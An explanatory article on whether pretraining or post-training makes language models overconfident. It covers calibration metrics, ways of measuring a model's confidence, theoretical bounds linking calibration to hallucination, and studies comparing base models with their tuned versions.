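# Does pretraining or post-training make language models overconfident?

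## Calibration, confidence and the stages of training

Chatbots run on large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Chatbots often give wrong answers with high confidence. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Overconfidence could arise in either of the two phases of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn that text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

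Whether pretraining or post-training makes a model overconfident depends partly on what one measures as confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. None of the replies expressed doubt, yet three different dates in three tries suggest that the model assigned no great probability to any of them. The wording therefore looks overconfident, though the underlying probabilities may not be, and pretraining and post-training may affect the two differently.

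Developers publish little that would show whether pretraining or post-training makes models overconfident. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did describe how training on human preferences affected calibration.

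### What each stage optimizes

Pretraining produces a base model by fitting a probability distribution to text. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. Kalai and colleagues treat this as density estimation, the statistical problem of approximating a distribution from samples. The loss does not measure truth, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one.

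A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model (one that has been through post-training), gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

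Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on different text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model saw in training, defines SFT as next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and responses. A chat template marks the user and assistant turns in each example, and the model learns to write the assistant's turns, playing a character called the Assistant persona. Because the loss applies to each token, SFT raises the probability of the particular responses in the data, including whatever tone of certainty they have.

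Preference training works on whole responses. People, or other models, compare two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these judgments, then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. Lambert points out that this gives the model examples of what to avoid, which SFT lacks. However, the reward model only approximates what people want, so optimizing a language model too hard for its scores can make the responses worse.

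Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces RLHF's reward model with an automatic checker. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, assigns a fixed reward if the checker finds the answer correct and zero otherwise. This suits mathematics and instructions where a program can check compliance. The reward depends only on the answer, so the confidence the model expresses doesn't affect it unless developers add a separate term for confidence.

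The stages of training can overlap. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and intermediate versions (checkpoints) from every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. "Midtraining" then used another 100 billion tokens of code, mathematics and general knowledge, deliberately including instruction data and worked reasoning. The Olmo 3 base model had already been trained on text resembling an assistant's work before post-training began, so comparing a base model with its tuned version does not always compare raw web text with assistant training. The institute then applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. One variant, RL-Zero, applies RLVR directly to the base model, which helps to separate the effect of RLVR from the effects of SFT and DPO. For the 32-billion-parameter model, base training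 took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested a version of the widely held view that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches format and style. Six open base models and their tuned counterparts judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the change came during SFT. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. Neither task measures a model's confidence in its own answers, so the results are only suggestive about overconfidence, but they show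 that post-training can change a model's judgments while leaving the information behind them largely intact.

### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence p, a fraction p are right:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer. A reliability diagram shows it by sorting answers into bins by confidence and plotting each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

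Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by how many answers fall in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ that bin's accuracy and average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ in each answer and the outcome zᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

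Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. Neither directly measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

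Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and assigns confidence 0.9 to every answer. All answers fall in one bin, so ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. Each right answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. If the confidence were 0.7 for every answer instead, ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.21, but the confidence scores still wouldn't help anyone identify the 30 wrong answers. The table compares these two cases with two others that have the same 70 right answers.

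| Confidence over 100 answers | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 on all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on 50 (35 right), 0.5 on 50 (35 right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on 60 (54 right), 0.4 on 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The model that splits its confidence between 0.9 and 0.5 has the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC as the one that is at 0.9 throughout, although it is overconfident on half the questions and underconfident on the other half. Because ECE takes absolute values, a large ECE does not by itself show overconfidence, and a rise in ECE after post-training does not by itself show which way the model moved. Reporting the direction of the error as well solves this. *Overconfidence is Key* (2024) uses a signed "net calibration error", which can be zero while ECE is large,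 and *V-ECE* (2026) splits the error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part.

ECE is an average, so it can also hide the errors that matter most. A model with a modest overall ECE can still make a fair number of confident errors, defined here as wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of 0.95 or more.

Discrimination improves the Brier score, as the bottom row shows. The score equals calibration error minus resolution (how far accuracy varies between confidence levels) plus the inherent uncertainty of the questions. With 70% of answers right, the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A constant confidence of 0.9 adds a calibration error of 0.2² = 0.04, and the resolution of the model in the bottom row subtracts 0.06.

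Differences in accuracy distort comparisons of ECE between models. Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.9. If one gets 70 of 100 questions right and the other gets 85, their ECEs are 0.20 and 0.05, even though they assign confidence in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found this effect across mainstream model families. The further one model's accuracy was above another's, the further its ECE tended to be below the other's (a correlation of −0.67). When they compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, the ranking often reversed. Post-training changes accuracy too, so comparing the raw ECE of a base model with that of its tuned version can mislead in either direction.

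### Reading confidence from a model

All these measures need a confidence value for each answer, and there are several ways to get one.

The answer probability is the probability the model itself assigns to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of several tokens it is a product, each token's probability given the question and the tokens before it:

p(answer | question) = Πₜ p(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens)

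Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead. Paraphrases are a more awkward problem, because equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that one token stands for each answer. Much of the evidence on base models comes from such tests and does not necessarily apply to open questions.

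The probability a model assigns to a fixed answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five tuned models had already given on four question sets and measured their probabilities in different contexts. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. With the same weights, answers and grading, the models were underconfident in 18 of 20 settings on the bare question and overconfident in all 20 on the fuller prompt. Discrimination also improved on the fuller prompt, with AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76. The effect was weaker in the base versions of the same models.

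Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True). They show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability it assigns to "(A)". This avoids the paraphrase problem, since the probability concerns whether the answer is right, not how it is phrased. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities were near 50% and poorly calibrated. Worked examples improved the calibration, and showing the model several of its own sampled answers helped it tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

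Agreement between repeated samples gives a measure of confidence without access to the model's probabilities. An evaluator asks the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in the generation, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the share that agree as the confidence. The question about Kalai's birthday would score very low. The method requires generating ten answers instead of one.

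Stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. The format may be a probability between 0 and 1, a percentage, or a phrase chosen from a list. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a list of thirteen phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". The model generates this answer as text, so the answer reflects what the model has learned about how people and assistants talk about certainty, as well as anything it computes about the question. In practice, the values cluster near the top of the scale.

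Finally, a model's confidence should guide whether it answers or abstains. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores nothing, then answering is worthwhile only when confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ). At a penalty of 10 the threshold is 0.91, and at 100 it is 0.99. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put penalties from 0.1 to 100 in the prompt and found that models almost never abstained, even when their own stated confidence made it the better choice. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged about 0.51 at the higher penalties, and its average score, normalized by the size of the penalty, was −0.69. Applying the threshold rule to its stated confidences would have raised that score to about zero.

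These readings can disagree within one model. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a percentage, as one of five labels, and as a decision to answer or pass. The three formats barely correlated, with 0.25 the highest correlation for any pair. The models gave a percentage of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in about a quarter of those, under a penalty that made passing worthwhile only below 67%. After recalibration, stated confidence had the lowest ECE of the signals compared, lower than agreement between samples, but only half the resolution. Its ECE was low because it stayed close to the average accuracy, much like the constant 0.7 in the table.

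Only one of the five models was a base model, and it used essentially two of the five confidence labels, CERTAIN and NO_IDEA. Ghosh and colleagues had planned to compare it with its tuned version but had to abandon the test. Answer probabilities are available at every stage of training, but models may not state their confidence in a way worth analysing until post-training teaches them to.

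## Why pretraining tends to give calibrated answer probabilities

The pretraining loss contains no term for calibration, yet a model minimizes it only by matching its probabilities to the frequencies in the text. Suppose a certain passage continues with A in 70% of texts and with B in the other 30%. If the model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its expected loss is

L(q) = −0.7 · ln q − 0.3 · ln(1 − q)

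The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss is lowest. The loss is 0.61 there, 0.69 at 0.5, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99. It grows without limit as q approaches 1, because B still occurs 30% of the time. But a model that always picks A is right 70% of the time whether it gives A a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so accuracy alone doesn't favor 0.7.

With any number of possible continuations, the expected loss is the entropy of the true distribution p, which no model can remove, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution q from p, which is zero only when the two match:

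L(q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Most passages occur too rarely for a model to learn their exact frequencies, so no model matches the data distribution p everywhere. Calibration requires much less than that. Suppose that, across all the positions where a model gives its top token a probability of 0.9, that token actually follows only 70% of the time. Even if the model can't tell which 70%, it could cut its average loss on these positions by about 0.15 nats by lowering that probability to 0.7.

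### The rescaling argument

Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole answers. They count the plausible wrong answers to a question, |E|, and consider the set S of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. For a birthday in a fixed format there are 364 wrong dates, so S holds the answers with a probability above about 0.27%. Their miscalibration term δ compares the probability the model puts on S with the share of the training text that falls in S:

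δ = |p̂(S) − p(S)|

Here p̂ is the model's distribution and p is that of the text. Now multiply the model's probability for everything in S by a factor s, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The loss becomes

L(s) = constant − p(S) · ln s + ln(s · p̂(S) + 1 − p̂(S))

The slope of the loss at s = 1, the unmodified model, is p̂(S) − p(S), and δ is the size of that slope. If a model puts 60% of its probability on S but only 50% of the text falls there, the slope is 0.1, and making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. The slope is zero at a minimum, so any model flexible enough to approximate this correction should finish pretraining with δ close to zero.

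This is a fairly weak kind of calibration. δ measures calibration at a single threshold, whereas ECE covers all confidence levels. A model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero, though it would be useless. The argument also holds only for text like the training text.

### Text and truth

The derivation also holds when A is false. If 70% of texts repeat a misconception, a model minimizes its loss by giving the misconception a probability of 0.7, even though it is never the right answer. Pretraining alone has then made the model overconfident about the world, although it is calibrated to the text. The difference between calibration to the text and calibration to the world is small where writers are mostly right, as they probably are on exam questions and trivia.

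Kalai and colleagues list errors copied from the training text as a separate cause of false output. They also list questions unlike anything common in that text, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

This kind of overconfidence might be expected on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, say that miscalibration there would be consistent with their theory, because the questions do not resemble a fair sample of the training text. Kadavath and colleagues had already tested their base models on it and found the large ones well calibrated, provided the prompt listed the possible answers with letters. A plausible explanation is that lettered options look like an exam, and the answers that follow in exam-like text are usually correct. If so, the same base model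 could be calibrated on a misconception in one format and overconfident about it in another.

### Why a calibrated model produces falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a lower bound on how often a calibrated base model must get facts wrong, even if its training text has no errors. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule, such as birthdays or what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't apply to systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

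The proof relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the probability that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthdays are stated only once, then roughly 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind will be about people whose birthdays the corpus lacks.

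A calibrated model must reserve about that much probability for birthdays it has not seen, since reserving less would raise its loss on new text. But for an unfamiliar person it has no evidence about which of the 365 dates is right, so it spreads the reserved probability over all of them, and 364 of them are wrong. So about 20% of the birthdays it generates will be false.

Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. Let r be the share of training examples whose question occurs only once, N the number of examples and |E| the number of wrong answers to each question. With 99% probability,

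error rate ≥ r − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays with r = 0.2 and 100 million training examples, the two middle terms are 0.005 and 0.015, so the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. They also prove that some calibrated model achieves an error rate of about r, so the bound is close to the best possible.

A calibrated model gives each of these false birthdays a probability of only about 0.3%. They still read as confident, because people who write down a birthday rarely add that they are guessing. Kalai and Vempala similarly argue that a model is unlikely to break off after an invented premise and admit that it has no idea, because its training data contain few such retractions. Calibration also limits the confident errors defined earlier, since a calibrated model is wrong on at most 5% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.95 or more.

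The formula subtracts δ, so a model can make fewer errors than the other terms imply only by being miscalibrated. A lookup table that answers the questions it covers and otherwise replies "I don't know" never errs, but it is a poor model of text, and its δ is large. This is why Kalai and colleagues hold that such errors are inevitable only for base models. Their summary for OpenAI notes that a model can always abstain. Post-training could teach it to, although tests that give no credit for abstaining discourage this. The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), still attributes unavoidable pretraining errors to one-off details and not to recurring regularities such as grammar.

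The bound therefore depends on how often each kind of fact appears. Kalai and Vempala consider a hypothetical in which half of all posts about who ate what and where occur only once. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the posts of this kind that it generates. Titles of published articles are repeated many times in citations, CVs and indexes, so the bound does not imply that a model will make up references. That well-known failure needs another explanation, such as too little capacity to store every title.

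In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 records about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records rose only about half as much because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

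They then fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies and deliberately worsened the calibration by repeating a few of the examples. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false output by roughly 40%, because the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and gave less probability to the uncertain cases. However, its accuracy on direct questions stopped improving. In two GPT-2 models, false output fell by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came at the start of training. Overconfidence of this kind can therefore reduce false output while making calibration worse.

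Some of the proof's assumptions are quite strong: each document states one fact, the training text contains no falsehoods, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use much weaker assumptions to show that errors occur, but they don't show how many. If a model is calibrated and the corpus leaves anything out, the model gives some probability to things it has never seen, and such a model produces falsehoods with high probability.

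In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. In a structured science, a model can tell that some unseen statements are more plausible than others, so part of the probability it reserves for unseen statements falls on true ones. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it to propose chemical formulas with given properties. The more one-off examples the training set contained, the more often the models found materials that were added to the database only later. In gpt-oss-20b, tested on held-out materials from the same period as the training data, wrong proposals also increased. The 20% figure therefore applies much better to birthdays than to chemistry.

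### Evidence from multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest test of whether base models are calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of these questions. In almost all cases calibration improved with size, and the largest models were very well calibrated. Adding five worked examples to the prompt improved calibration further. Across the tasks in one large collection, they saw no clear relation between a model's accuracy and its calibration. When they turned the questions into true-or-false judgments, the 52-billion-parameter model remained well calibrated except at extreme probabilities, where it was overconfident.

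Newer base models give similar results. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six of them on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects.

| Base model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.171 |
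| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.114 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.142 |

Gemma 3 4B got only half the questions right but was still about as well calibrated as Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models were slightly better calibrated in the Llama and Qwen families, while the larger Gemma was worse. These ECEs cover all four options of every question, not just the model's choice, which tends to make them smaller because most options get a low probability and are wrong. They also don't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The base models were well calibrated only in their answer probabilities. When they had to write their confidence as a percentage, their ECEs ranged from 0.17 to 0.52.

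### From tokens to meanings

Calibration over single tokens guarantees little about longer answers. Kalai and Vempala give the example of old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated token by token but write gibberish. The relevant calibration for an open question is over meanings, adding up the probabilities of all phrasings of an answer.

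Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how often 50 sampled replies to the same question agreed, and counted the model as correct if the most common answer was right. They ran more than 650 experiments on base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Larger models may have been better calibrated in the earlier multiple-choice results mainly because they cope better with that format, though no experiment here tests that directly.

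Nakkiran and colleagues extend the rescaling argument. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions where it gives its top answer 70% probability. It could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every phrasing of that answer on those questions. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss.

They then assume that pretraining makes all the easy improvements. But the correction has to happen token by token, so it is easy only if the model can predict, before writing anything, how its answers would be distributed. The model doesn't need to be able to identify the right answer. They have proved only weaker versions of the assumption and of the claim about which corrections are easy, so the full explanation is still a conjecture.

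It makes a testable prediction, which they checked on grade-school math problems. For each of several Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to output the model's own distribution of answers directly from the question. The models tended to be well calibrated where the add-on succeeded and less well calibrated where it failed.

### Conditions that spoil calibration

Prompts can worsen calibration by making the task unfamiliar. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Adding twenty worked examples to the prompt did not fix this. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, the type used in training, but often poorly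 calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion, where the predicted probabilities were mostly too low.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports much higher calibration errors for base models than the MMLU tests do. The models sorted users' messages by what the user wanted, with no examples in the prompt. The ECE was 0.17 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.22 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B, though some of the gap may come from the approximate confidence measure. Rewording a question seems to harm calibration less. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), averaging the Llama 2 base model's answers over several paraphrases hardly improved its calibration, which suggests it was already well calibrated on each one.

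Training too many times on the same text can also worsen calibration, because the argument requires low loss on new text, not only on the training set. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained on the same examples for three or five passes instead of one, calibration error on new materials rose, most of all where one-off examples were common. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. Developers of image classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop earlier.

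Base models can be poorly calibrated when they reason step by step before answering. They usually can't predict their final answer at the outset, so the condition in the theory fails. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once, but underconfident when they reasoned first. On the grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples.

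Base models also drift towards underconfidence as they generate longer text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of the text that models generate, a measure of how uncertain they are at each step, with their loss on human text. The two should be equal in a calibrated model. In base models, the entropy starts close to the loss and rises above it as the text gets longer.

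During training the model always continues human text, but in use it continues its own output, where one odd token can lead to more. Calibration error shrank slowly with model size, roughly as size to the power −0.05 for ordinary text and −0.3 for code. At those rates, a model ten times larger would have about 11% less error on ordinary text and about half the error on code.

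## Answer probabilities before and after post-training

The most direct way to see how post-training changes answer probabilities is to give a model the same questions before and after it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of this kind, which uses a subset of MMLU. For each question, OpenAI recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D. It then sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the letters in each bin were right, with one reliability diagram for each stage. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration much worse.

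When a plot covers all four letters, average confidence and average accuracy are both about 25% however badly calibrated the model is, because the four probabilities for a question add up to about one and exactly one letter is right. Overconfidence appears in the plot as a tilt, in which letters with high probabilities are right less often than those probabilities imply and letters with low probabilities are right more often.

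A change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the result. OpenAI also tested both versions on multiple-choice questions from professional and academic exams, and they did equally well on average. However, the diagrams cover only one model, don't include a numerical calibration error, and compare only the start and end of post-training. OpenAI did not publish its training method in detail, so nobody outside the company could tell which stage made calibration worse. The report is still a standard reference, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the general claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

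### An early attempt to separate the stages

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by doing the post-training themselves. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open base model from Meta, on either Alpaca, which has 52,000 instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, which has 11,000 single exchanges written by volunteers. They trained for three passes over the data, and cut the two sets to the same size when comparing them. They then measured ECE on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, producing the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and MMLU.

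SFT generally worsened calibration on all three tasks, and additional passes over the training data worsened it more. Training on Alpaca worsened it the most. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this is because Alpaca's examples resemble one another, since the OpenAI model produced them from only 175 seed tasks. In one case, a single pass over OpenAssistant left the model better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but later passes undid the gain. Calibration worsened much less with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added parameters. With LoRA, further passes often raised ECE by only about 0.001.

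By contrast, calibration mostly improved with more pretraining in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. This may be because pretraining covers a vast and varied body of text, while fine-tuning repeats a small set of examples.

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model they had tuned on Alpaca, using responses ranked by GPT-4 rather than people. ECE did not rise significantly over three passes. This is fairly weak evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration, because they used LoRA, which they had just found to limit such harm, and started from a model whose calibration SFT had already worsened.

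### Separating the weights from the chat template

Post-training changes a model's weights, and people usually use the tuned model through a chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes using MMLU and the same six models, which came from three families and had well-calibrated base versions. They tested each base model, then its tuned version with the same plain-text prompt, then the tuned version with its chat template. In every condition, they read the probabilities of the four answer letters at the point where the answer should come.

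| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
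| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 68.1% | 72.9% |

On average, tuning added 13 points to ECE and the template added just under 3 more. The Brier score also worsened at both steps in every model, with the mean rising from 0.153 to 0.217 and then 0.232. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template. In the two Llama models, however, the template raised ECE about as much as tuning did, while in Qwen3 4B tuning added 19.7 points and the template only 0.2.

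Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE covers all four options, but the numbers look like ECEs for the chosen answer alone. If a model put all its probability on one option per question, it would be overconfident by its error rate on the quarter of options it chose, and underconfident by a third of that rate on the rest. Its ECE over all the options would therefore be half its error rate. Gemma 3 4B with the template has an error rate of 41.9%, so this ECE would be 0.21. The published figure is 0.42, which matches the full error rate.

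If these ECEs refer to the chosen answers, Gemma 3 4B gave nearly all its answers a probability close to 1, although more than 40% of them were wrong. The six base models' average confidence must have been within about 6 points of their average accuracy, so between 62% and 74%. If the tuned models' calibration error comes entirely from overconfidence, their average confidence with the template was about 95%. That is at least 20 points higher than the base models' average, while accuracy rose by less than 5 points.

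On this reading, a tuned model can have a lower ECE just because it is more accurate. Gemma 3 27B has a much lower ECE than Gemma 3 4B, but its ECE is also nearly equal to its error rate (25.5%). Its ECE is lower because more of its answers were correct, not because it gave them lower confidence.

The same pattern appears with P(True). The mean ECE was 0.10 for the base models, 0.27 for the tuned models without the template and 0.29 with it. The template lowered the error in three of the six models, so its effect is less consistent than that of tuning.

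*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Tuning changed accuracy by at most three points, raising it in three models and lowering it in four. But ECE rose from between 0.02 and 0.07 to between 0.33 and 0.66. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy went from 43.6% to 43.1%, while ECE went from 0.06 to 0.45.

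The effect also occurs outside multiple choice. When Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among sampled answers to open questions, many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. An exception was grade-school mathematics, where tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident, although they were overconfident on harder mathematics problems.

### From SFT to RLVR

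*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows one model through every stage of post-training. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 8B from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and published a checkpoint after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. Each checkpoint answered 22,267 short factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things, and 9,758 from the trivia set TriviaQA. The models always chose the most probable next token, and confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The table gives right and wrong answers with confidence of 0.95 or more as percentages of all questions.

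| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong, as a share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Compared with the base model, confident errors were about four times as common after SFT and nearly 14 times as common after RLVR. Confident right answers also became almost four times as common, so part of the rise in confident errors reflects the model giving high probabilities to many more of its answers. The last column, calculated from the other two, adjusts for this. Only the base model stays within the 5% error rate that calibration allows at this level of confidence.

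SFT increased the number of confident errors by the largest factor, and DPO by the largest amount. SFT and DPO each raised the figure in the last column by nearly 4 percentage points, and RLVR raised it by about 2. The checkers in Tülu 3's RLVR stage graded mathematics and instruction following, so this stage seems to have raised the model's confidence on trivia without training it on trivia.

Huang and colleagues ran DPO on a tuned version of Mistral-7B, making repeated passes over the same preference data. Between the first and eighth passes, confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%.

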